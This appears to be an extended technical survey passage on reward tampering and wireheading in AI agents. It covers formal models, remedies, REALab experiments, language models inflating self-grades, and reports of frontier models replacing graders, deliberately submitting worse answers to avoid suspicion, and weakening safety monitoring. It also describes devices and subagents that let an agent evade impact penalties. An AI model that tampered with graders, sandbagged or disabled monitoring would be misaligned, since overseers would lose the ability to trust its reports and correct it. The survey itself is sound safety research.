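The agent in this model acts only once, so the model leaves out the time that tampering takes. That time can decide the matter. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 at every step, while tampering takes three steps without any reward and then pays 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

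Honest work: 0.6 / (1 − γ)

Tampering: γ³ / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 7.29 and honest work 6, but at γ = 0.8, tampering is worth 2.56 and honest work 3. The two are equal when γ³ = 0.6, or γ ≈ 0.843.

The agent therefore gains by tampering only if it can reach the channel, knows that it can, and looks far enough ahead to recover the three lost steps. If the agent counts all rewards equally but plans only *m* steps ahead, honest work yields 0.6*m* and tampering yields *m* − 3, so tampering yields more only if the agent plans at least eight steps ahead. *AIXIjs* shows the same effect with an agent that plans six steps ahead. The agent searches the grid normally until the tile that alters its sensors is within that range, and then goes straight to it.

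An agent can gain by trying to tamper even if it is unsure that tampering will work. If it would return to honest work after a failure, the attempt is worth making at γ = 0.9 when the chance of success is above about 56%. Making the channel harder to reach reduces the gain from tampering, but how much this helps depends on γ. If tampering took five steps instead of three, its value at γ = 0.9 would fall to 5.90 and honest work would be the better plan. At γ = 0.99, the agent would still gain if tampering took 50 steps.

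The discount factor matters only because tampering initially lowers the agent's reward. Africa and Ting prove that without this initial loss, the agent gains by tampering at every discount factor. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and immediately gives the maximum reward of 1, and that honest actions give at most some smaller amount. The agent then loses the difference on each honest step, 0.4 in the example, so it would tamper even if it maximized only its next reward. A language model that grades its own answers and is rewarded with the grade comes close to this case.

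An agent has less reason to tamper when the reward it can gain by doing so is limited. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studies an agent with three needs that grow over time. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" is the sum of their squares, initially 0.75. At each step the agent earns the amount by which its drive falls, or loses the amount by which it rises. A special action resets all three needs to zero. Repeating this action gains the agent little, because the needs must grow before it can relieve them, and it loses reward as they grow. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they total at most 0.75. Discounting does not raise this limit.

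The agent earns a separate reward for its task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks and found, for every layout, a plan that completed the task and earned more than 0.75 in total. With the reset action available, the best plans he found used it once or twice and then completed the task, so a perfect planner in this design would tamper a little and still do its work. But the agents Metoyer trained with the reset action mostly failed the task, so capping the reward from tampering does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the better plan.

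### Three targets of tampering

The reward channel has several parts, which Everitt and colleagues separate with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the influence along the path may be zero.

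These diagrams show three targets for tampering: the reward function, the feedback that trains it, and its inputs. In one version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, two numbers stored on the grid set the reward for each rock and each diamond. The designer wants diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. A user standing on the grid corrects the numbers if the agent visits. The agent can also step on the numbers and switch each between −1 and 1. It earns the most by setting both to 1 and collecting everything. The agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the numbers, and with the feedback when it walks around the user to avoid correction. Forging a software update is also feedback tampering, because the agent imitates the channel its designers use to send corrections.

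Putting fake diamonds on the camera lens is a form of input tampering. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it earns the most by covering all four with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. But the agent uses the same camera to find its way, so the fake diamonds also block its own view. If the designer gives the reward function a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the incentive to tamper, although a designer might expect a dedicated camera to be safer.

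### Tampering by partially embedded agents

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) calls an agent partially embedded if its actions can directly alter parts of its own machinery, and identifies six such parts.

| What the agent alters | Example | When this can raise reward | Demonstrated in AIXIjs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwriting the number in memory | Whenever the agent maximises the number it receives | Yes |
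| Reward function | Giving every state the maximum reward | Whenever the agent maximises the number it receives | Yes |
| Observation signal | Replacing every later camera image | When reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | Making every square look like gold | When reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Belief | Editing the stored belief about the room | When reward depends on beliefs | No |
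| Belief update | Replacing the program that forms beliefs | When reward depends on beliefs | No |

The third column shows why moving the reward to another part of the system does not by itself solve the problem. If the reward came directly from the true state, the agent would gain nothing by altering its camera. Real machines have to calculate reward from observations, so the agent can gain by altering the camera. If the designer instead rewards a cleaning robot for believing the room is tidy, the robot may gain by editing that belief. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether a sound rule for updating beliefs would prevent this, since the beliefs and the rule are both stored in memory the robot might be able to change.

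*AIXIjs* already had a demonstration of tampering with the reward signal. Majha and colleagues added three demonstrations by changing what the special tile does. On grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares, the agents did not always detect the opportunity to tamper, but they took it consistently once their planning horizon was long enough. The results fit the diagrams, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would discover a way to tamper on its own, because the programmers had built the tile and fixed its effect.

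Majha and colleagues also define a "wirehead-vulnerable" agent as one that behaves differently from a dualistic agent because it has access to its own parts. They concede that this definition may also cover a few desirable changes, such as improving how the agent collects observations.

### Judging future outcomes by the present reward function

The best-understood remedy changes which reward function the agent uses when it plans. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive, so it scores each future state with whatever function will be in force at the time. The alternative is to score all future states with the present function. If R₁ is the function in force now and R₂ and R₃ are those in force later, the two sums are

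Ordinary agent: R₁(*s*₁) + R₂(*s*₂) + R₃(*s*₃) + …

Present function only: R₁(*s*₁) + R₁(*s*₂) + R₁(*s*₃) + …

In the example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent can tamper by rewriting its reward function to return 1 while the work goes undone. The ordinary agent values this plan at 7.29. The present reward function gives 0 to a future without work, so an agent that judges plans by that function values tampering at 0 and doing the work at 6. Everitt and colleagues credit this way of judging plans to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, and list Daniel Dewey among those who developed it. Some researchers call the problem it solves the "easy problem of wireheading".

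The remedy can give an agent a reason to protect its present reward function, even from its designers, if the agent expects a changed function to change its later behaviour. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would follow its present function forever. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. In the grid it happens to meet the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it will not protect the function from accidents or hackers either.

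Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that this remedy also requires an agent to simulate a future before evaluating it. Model-free agents learn the value of actions directly, without an explicit model of the world, so they seem to have no way to separate the two steps.

The most serious gap is that the present reward function still needs inputs. Suppose the function scores camera images, and the agent plans to rig its camera instead of rewriting the function. The function gives the rigged images 1 at every step, so tampering is worth 7.29 again. Everitt and Hutter explain in the 2018 report that observations are harder to protect because they come earlier in the causal chain, between the hidden state of the world and the reward function. The agent can hold the function fixed while it plans, but it can't hold the world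 fixed because it knows the world only through its sensors.

### Learning the true reward function from evidence

Protecting the present reward function is also the wrong aim if that function is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that try to maximise the reward function their designers intended, and treat feedback as evidence about it. Such an agent gains nothing by forging feedback that it knows to be false. But it may have an incentive to get more information by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to the intended function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this relation from data.

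Another version uses the feedback the designers would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. It relies on the same kind of prediction as the inaction baseline.

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning also treats reward as evidence, and it adds a constraint on beliefs. A chess example shows why the constraint is needed. The agent has two hypotheses about the true utility function. Under *u*₁, which has probability 2/3, losing is worth −1. Under *u*₂, which has probability 1/3, losing is worth 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only *u*₂ allows a reward of 1 after a loss, so without the constraint the agent would conclude that *u*₂ is true and value the loss at 1. It would then prefer losing to the neutral position, although *u*₁ was more likely at the start. The tampering raises the agent's score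 indirectly, by creating false evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy.

The constraint allows an action only if, in every state *s* it might lead to and for every reward *r*,

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*)

B is the probability that the agent will receive the reward *r*, taking any rigging into account. C is the probability that *r* is the true utility of the state, given the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. After a rigged loss, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under B but only 1/3 under C, so the agent is not allowed to choose that action. It is allowed to lose without rigging the reward, but the expected value of doing so is 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

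Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of an action becomes

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) · C(*u*) · *u*(*s*)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The received reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain from raising it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually gets. The designer does not need to list the ways of tampering either, since the constraint refers only to the agent's beliefs.

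The proof covers only one action followed by one reward. It also requires that B and C agree wherever the sensor is intact, and that at least one action satisfy the constraint. To build C from B, the designer needs some states in which the sensor is known to be sound. Two such states were enough in Everitt and Hutter's toy example, which had 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, but a designer couldn't assume two would be enough for a robot in a city. The constraint also permits some harmless distortions, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, where the agent expected 0 anyway. A utility function can itself place value on a high sensor reading, and an agent that considers such functions likely may still rig the sensor.

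### Rewards computed from modelled states

Hibbard proposed that designers compute reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its latest observation. A cleaning robot with such a reward gains nothing by covering its camera, because it remembers the dirt and its model includes nothing that would have removed it. Taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens doesn't help either, because the model predicts that the floor behind the picture is still dirty, and the reward function scores that predicted floor.

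This closes the gap left by the present-function remedy, provided that the reward function can read the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that this reading can easily fail. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour after a switch to the second. An agent might also find belief states that the function misreads. Everitt and colleagues partly solve this problem by having the agent plan with its present model as well as its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the model.

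The agent's model of the world must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about models that are poor in general, but a model can also be accurate about almost everything and wrong only about what lies behind one sensor. An agent with such a model could be very competent and still be wrong about what its designer wants to measure.

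### When the model learns from corrupted observations

A belief cannot contain more information than the observations and actions from which the agent formed it. Suppose a robot starts out thinking that a room is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and its model treats the camera as right 90% of the time, with independent errors. After one image of a clean floor, its confidence that the room is clean is 90%. After three, it is

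0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose the camera has been stuck on an image of a clean floor from the start. The robot sees the same three images and reaches the same 99.9% confidence, although it has learned nothing about the room. More images only make it more confident.

None of the remedies can correct this error. The present reward function and a reward computed from the modelled state both give a high score to a room that the robot wrongly believes is clean. Value reinforcement learning compares B with C, but if the designer builds C from the stuck camera's reports, believing them to be sound, B and C can contain the same error and agree perfectly. The comparison detects a distortion only if the agent's beliefs already represent it as one.

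Deliberate tampering is easier to handle than a fault that the agent does not know about. A robot that tapes a picture over its own lens has a record of doing so, and a good model will discount the images that follow. This is why rewards based on beliefs can work in the grid with fake diamonds, where the agent's first observations are accurate and it can later clear its view and check. But a learning agent also has to learn its model. If developers train the model only to predict observations, it may not learn to distinguish a real diamond from a fake one that will look identical forever, because a model that ignores the difference predicts equally well. An agent that plans with such a model will value fake diamonds as highly as real ones, even though it never changes its reward function and reports its beliefs accurately.

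Some information has to come from outside the corrupted channel. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report considers a person who keeps correcting the learned reward function while the agent works. If the agent fools the function with false images, the person can mark the situation as bad, and the agent has to do something useful or find a new trick. How well this works depends on how quickly the function learns, how easily the agent can fool it again, and what the person can see. An agent that controls the person's news feed, or places its hand so that it only appears to hold an object, has corrupted the correction as well.

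## Do trained systems tamper with how they are measured?

An agent that plans to maximise its reward will tamper with the measurement whenever doing so increases that reward, but training may not produce such an agent. Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, argued in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that training usually doesn't. If he is right, the theory of the delusion box describes AIXI well but few of the systems that developers train.

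### Reward as a way of forming habits

Turner starts with what reward does in policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods adjust a neural network so that the choices leading up to a high reward become more likely in similar situations. For this to work, the network doesn't have to represent reward or have it as a goal.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so training strengthens the routines that recognise trash and pick it up. Turner questions whether the robot would later seize the button, even if it understood what the button does, because training has never strengthened a decision to act for the sake of a button press. A robot that cared about clearing trash would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to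 press buttons instead. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function reasons the same way, but Turner expects ordinary training to produce this reasoning without anyone designing it in.

According to textbook theorems, some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward if the agent explores every option. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If the robot never presses its reward button during training, no update favours pressing it. He therefore advises trainers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

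Turner argues that selecting for high reward favours systems that seek reward no more than systems that seek anything else that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only at a goal square, and that square is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. This argument shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but it leaves open which of the equally rewarded aims a network will learn.

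Turner grants that AIXI would seize its reward, and he limits his main argument to model-free methods. The argument may not hold even for those methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question about the essay, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A model-free algorithm can train a network that learns to plan, and its plans might aim at reward.

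Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system early in training would not think about reward, so the algorithm would have no such thoughts to strengthen. But before reinforcement learning begins, language models are trained on text that includes discussion of reward and AI. He now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts the model already has.

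### What would count as evidence

In a later essay, TurnTrout distinguishes reward optimisation from "specification gaming", which means finding an unintended way to earn a high score. For example, a program might contain the expected test answers instead of computing them. This kind of cheating doesn't contradict his claim, since a system can learn it as a habit.

He also says what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a system that, given a clear choice between completing a task and getting more reward without completing it, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

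Turner supports his view by citing *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

This test is strict because it requires the system to influence the signal. A system that cared only about reward would never meet that requirement if it could earn reward most easily by satisfying a sound grader. Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a high reward in its reasoning may only mean doing well, or may be imitating what it has read about AI.

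A robot that hides broken vases out of habit, because hiding them worked in training, can undermine an impact penalty as much as one that hides them to get a low penalty, since both lower their measured impact equally well. They differ in new situations, where the habit may no longer apply but a robot that seeks a low penalty will look for another way to get one.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

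Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they cannot show tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removes that protected channel. Its agents collect apples in a three-dimensional room, and all feedback passes through blocks in the same room. For example, the distance between two blocks along one axis might store the current reward. An agent that carries a block elsewhere changes the feedback it will read.

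In one task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved:

| What the blocks store | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The reward | Went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples |
| The action a skilled demonstrator would take | Gathered apples and left the blocks alone, scoring somewhat less than the demonstrator |
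| A rating of the agent's last action | Gathered apples until it came close to a block, then picked the block up and carried it |

The agent that learned from reward tampered with the blocks, as the theory predicts, because moving them changed the reading far more than collecting any apple did. The agent that learned from ratings tried only to get the best rating at each step, so it did not cross the room to reach a block, but it did tamper when collecting apples happened to bring it next to one. The imitating agent could in principle have fixed its blocks in place to make the demonstrator easier to copy, but it did not.

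These results don't show whether Turner or the theory of reward maximisers is right. The blocks were within reach throughout training, so an agent could bump into them while exploring and form a habit of carrying them. Turner anticipated this in his advice about the button. Kumar and colleagues also concede that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback intact. They can only measure the gap between the value written to a block and the value the agent reads.

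The REALab paper offered REALab as a test for new agent designs and left larger experiments to others. Later tests have mostly used language models, whose measuring equipment is software. In 2025, Africa and Ting still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited.

### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting gave language models the simplest possible control over their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, under three conditions:

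| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence each. The ROUGE metric scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

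Africa and Ting predicted the outcome with their lemma that costless tampering pays at any discount factor γ. The proof is short. An agent that tampers at every step earns the maximum reward of 1 each time, for a total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No policy can do better. If the agent instead acts honestly once, it earns on average at most *r* now, where *r* is below 1, and from the next step on it can earn at most 1 per step. Its total is therefore at most

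*r* + γ / (1 − γ)

The first expression exceeds the second by at least 1 − *r*, which is positive. For example, with γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, tampering is worth 10, while starting with an honest action is worth at most 9.6. In the self-grade condition, the tampering action is giving any answer with a grade of 1 attached.

On summarisation, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the self-grade condition, grade inflation reached about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on film reviews, and arithmetic grades were inflated too. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarisation strengthen the incentive to inflate grades, because a model has less chance of earning a high score by doing the task well.

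In the honest condition, where grades had no effect on reward, models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so only about 0.37 of the inflation on summarisation depended on the link between grade and reward. On film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, inflation in this condition was close to zero or negative.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because once the grade is the reward, better answers don't increase the reward and training doesn't push the model to improve them. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. One explanation is that it could already do single-digit arithmetic and training did not destroy the skill. Africa and Ting suggest a more complicated explanation, that capable models may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward that add up, but correct answers brought no reward in this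 condition.

The experiment is also weak evidence about whether models look for ways to tamper. The lemma describes an agent that chooses optimally, but training can produce high grades without one. Africa and Ting rewarded the models for inflating their grades, so each time a model happened to give itself a high grade, the algorithm made high grades more likely. The models learned to inflate, which shows that training will use an open channel, but they never had to discover the channel or weigh it against a task that also earned reward.

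Africa and Ting note that two small models and three tasks provide limited evidence, and that inflating a grade is a very simple form of tampering. They also warn that separating grades from reward may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades, because those models might do so to influence whether people trust or deploy them.

### Altered tests and graders in frontier models

Evaluators have since found the most capable models interfering with measurements without being asked to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave an early version of OpenAI's o3 two sets of programming and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the model cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4%). The RE-Bench cheating was concentrated in three tasks, with rates of 25%, 43% and 100%.

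Some of these runs altered the measurement itself. On one task o3 replaced the grading program with one that always gave a perfect score, and on another it interfered with the grader's timer. On the task where it cheated in all 21 runs, the sample METR describes shows o3 calculating the answer in advance so that a script seemed fast. This made the timing result misleading without altering the test, so it is closer to specification gaming than to wireheading. The 30.4% rate therefore covers cheating in general, and the rate of tampering with the measurement itself is lower.

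METR suggests that o3 tampered more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function there, though the harder tasks may also have contributed. The first explanation fits Kumar and colleagues' prediction that tampering would be harder to avoid when an agent has to handle its feedback mechanism to do the task.

Misunderstanding explains little of the behaviour. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all 10 times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, found cheating in 10 of 10 runs, and in 3 of 10 after an instruction with more detail about the situation. So the wording of a prompt can matter, but ten runs are too few to tell how much.

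The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat during training and kept doing so on similar tasks. This is close to Turner's account of reward, but it is not very reassuring, because the habit was general enough to work on graders that were new to the model.

Later models still cheat, at rates that vary with the test and the prompt:

- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more.
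- *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% on coding problems with no honest solution. A prompt against cheating lowered it to 20.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% of cases without the prompt and 37.5% with it.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%.

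These percentages are not comparable. The British institute, AISI, counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, including searching online for an existing solution, and says the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. When the models were asked about their behaviour afterwards, less than half of their answers described it as wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

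Cheating can make a measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

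These rates cover only the cheating that evaluators noticed. METR takes some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since that suggests OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic has already found a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

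Tampering also occurs outside tests. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in two cases in October, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Cheating rates cannot show whether a model follows a habit or acts on what it thinks will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing a model's beliefs about what is rewarded and checking whether its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse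 these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

Højmark and colleagues ran the test on an early and a late version of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
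|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's choices depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, and in harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four versions of o3, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of an invented European law. The influence of those three relative to each other changed comparatively little.

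Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to alter the test files. On one question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

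Evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader during training. When Anthropic suppressed that representation, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

These results count against Turner's 2022 expectation that reward would be at most a secondary concern for trained systems. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task done, it kept its promise and left the task undone in 91% of runs. That comes close to choosing reward over the task, although a model might also keep a promise for its own sake. But it does not meet Turner's conditions, because o3 was trying to satisfy the grader and did nothing to influence it.

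The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, and they can't rule out that the extra training changed the models in other ways. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. None of these experiments included an impact penalty. If the same sensitivity extends to such penalties, a model would be careful about the side effects it expects the penalty to detect and less careful about the rest.

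## Can an agent keep the penalty low by controlling what it observes?

An agent can get a low impact penalty by changing the world less, or by making the formula give a low number despite a large impact. When Turner proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018, he listed several tactics an agent might use to game it. One is observational wireheading, in which the agent controls its own future observations to keep the penalty low while its real impact is high.

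### A device that controls the observations

Turner describes an agent that builds a device to detect which utility function the agent is maximising. The device then shows the agent observations that leave its attainable utility unchanged, while the agent pursues its main goal without restraint. Turner credits the scheme to Daniel Demski, who suggested it when Turner visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group.

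The device exploits the way the agent calculates its penalty. The 2018 version of AUP scores auxiliary goals on actions and observations, so the agent's prediction of how well it could do at a goal is largely a prediction of what it would see. The device would infer the goal from the agent's behaviour and show the agent just enough success to match how well it could have done before.

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips considers taking over a factory. Its penalty uses two auxiliary goals, seeing a full shelf and seeing a thermometer reading of 20 °C. The score for each is the share of later time steps on which the agent sees it.

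| | Before the takeover | After it, without the device | After it, with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: sees a full shelf | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attainable: sees 20 °C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average change | – | 0.45 | 0 |

If the impact budget is 0.3, the scaled penalty for the takeover is 0.45/0.3 = 1.5. That exceeds any reward the agent can get from the main goal, so it leaves the factory alone. With the device in place, an agent trying to see full shelves would see a full shelf on 30% of time steps, however many shelves it filled. The penalty for the takeover is then 0.

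The device has to be out of the agent's reach, because attainable utility is calculated from the best possible plan for each goal. If the agent could switch the device off, the best plan for seeing full shelves would start by doing so, and the attainable score would return to about 0.9. The device must also detect when the agent is pursuing its main goal, and not interfere.

The agent can do this without holding a false belief. It knows what the device does, and its world model may correctly predict everything that happens in the factory. The penalty is low because the auxiliary goals concern future observations, which the agent also predicts correctly. A better world model would help a robot with a stuck camera, but it would not raise this agent's penalty.

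A commenter on Turner's proposal gave the example of an agent playing Go online against a friend. The agent irreversibly replaces the friend with a simple program, but the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat the friend, yet a utility function that checks later screens for the name and a winning game gives the same score as before. Turner replied that this utility function had never checked who the opponent was. The commenter answered that the name had been a good sign of who was playing until the agent's action made it unreliable. This answer is convincing because a function of observations can only check such signs.

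### What the theorem guarantees

By Turner's "no free attainable utility" theorem, any action that changes the agent's prospects for its main goal also changes its prospects for some other goal. Suppose a goal *u* gives every history half the score that the main goal *u*_A gives it. If an action raises the best expected score on *u*_A from 0.2 to 0.8, it also raises the best expected score on *u* from 0.1 to 0.4. So no device can keep the agent's prospects for every computable utility function unchanged while its prospects for its main goal improve. The penalty in the factory was exactly 0 only because the list had just two goals.

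But the theorem guarantees only that one other function changes, and that function may have very little weight in the penalty. Each extra bit in a function's program halves its weight. If the half-score function takes 110 bits to write, it adds only 0.3 · 2⁻¹¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, to the penalty, which is far too little on its own to stop the takeover.

Turner concedes that the theorem does not show that AUP meaningfully penalises every impactful action, but he argues informally that objectively impactful actions should incur a large penalty. He reasons that what makes such an action impactful cannot depend on anything as complicated as human values. It should therefore be simple to state, and many simple utility functions, which have large weights in the penalty, should be sensitive to it. Turner expects this to work especially well for gains in power, since power helps with almost any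 goal.

This is plausible as long as the agent's observations reflect the world. An agent that controls a factory can fill more shelves, and it would normally see more full shelves too. Observational wireheading breaks this connection, so functions of the agent's observations no longer reflect the power it gains over the factory.

### Armstrong's symmetry argument

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed twenty billion questions with Levinstein, turned this worry into a mathematical argument. He showed that AUP can give about the same penalty to an action that transforms the world and one that does nothing.

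His agent has three actions of interest on its first turn. The first is the usual null action ∅. The second, *null*, has the same effect as ∅ but a different label. The third, *build*, creates a powerful subagent that controls everything the agent will observe. Whatever the agent does afterwards, the subagent shows it what it would have seen after an idle first turn. Apart from this, the subagent maximises the agent's main goal. All later observations therefore have the same probabilities after any of the three actions.

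Utility functions that depend only on observations therefore add nothing to the penalty for *build*. But a history also contains the agent's actions, so some utility functions depend on which label the agent chose first. Armstrong handles these with a swap, σ, which changes the first label from *build* to *null* or from *null* to *build*, and leaves histories that start with any other label unchanged. Each utility function *u* then has a partner σ(*u*), which scores a history as *u* scores the swapped history.

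The partner's program is the program for *u* plus a short instruction to swap two labels. The two programs are therefore about equally long and have about the same weight. Since the observations are the same in either case, *build* changes the attainable value of *u* by exactly as much as *null* changes that of σ(*u*). Adding up over all utility functions gives

Penalty(*build*) ≈ Penalty(*null*)

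For instance, suppose one 10-bit utility function scores 1 if the first action was *build*, and another scores 1 if it was *null*. Choosing *build* raises the first from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0, while *null* does the opposite. Either way, the penalty from this pair is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the instruction to swap the labels takes *c* bits, the total penalties for *build* and *null* can differ by a factor of at most 2^*c*, or 8 when *c* = 3, however much the subagent changes the world.

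The argument shows that the designer can't fix the problem by tightening the budget. A budget strict enough to forbid *build* would, up to that constant factor, also forbid an action that has no effect. The argument does not prove that the penalty for *build* is close to zero, because some functions depend on labels and so even *null* gets a penalty.

Armstrong admits to "a slight cheat" in the setup. He says the subagent maximises the main goal, for example by making paperclips, but AUP's goals are functions of histories, and a history contains no paperclips. He answers that a history implies something about the world, so the main goal could be the agent's best guess about the number of paperclips. That guess rises steeply after *build*, because the agent knows what the subagent will do. But this goal also has a partner, the number of paperclips the agent would infer if it mixed up the two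 labels, which rises just as steeply after *null*. A person can see that the partner is a silly measure of paperclips, but its program is almost as short, so AUP gives it almost the same weight.

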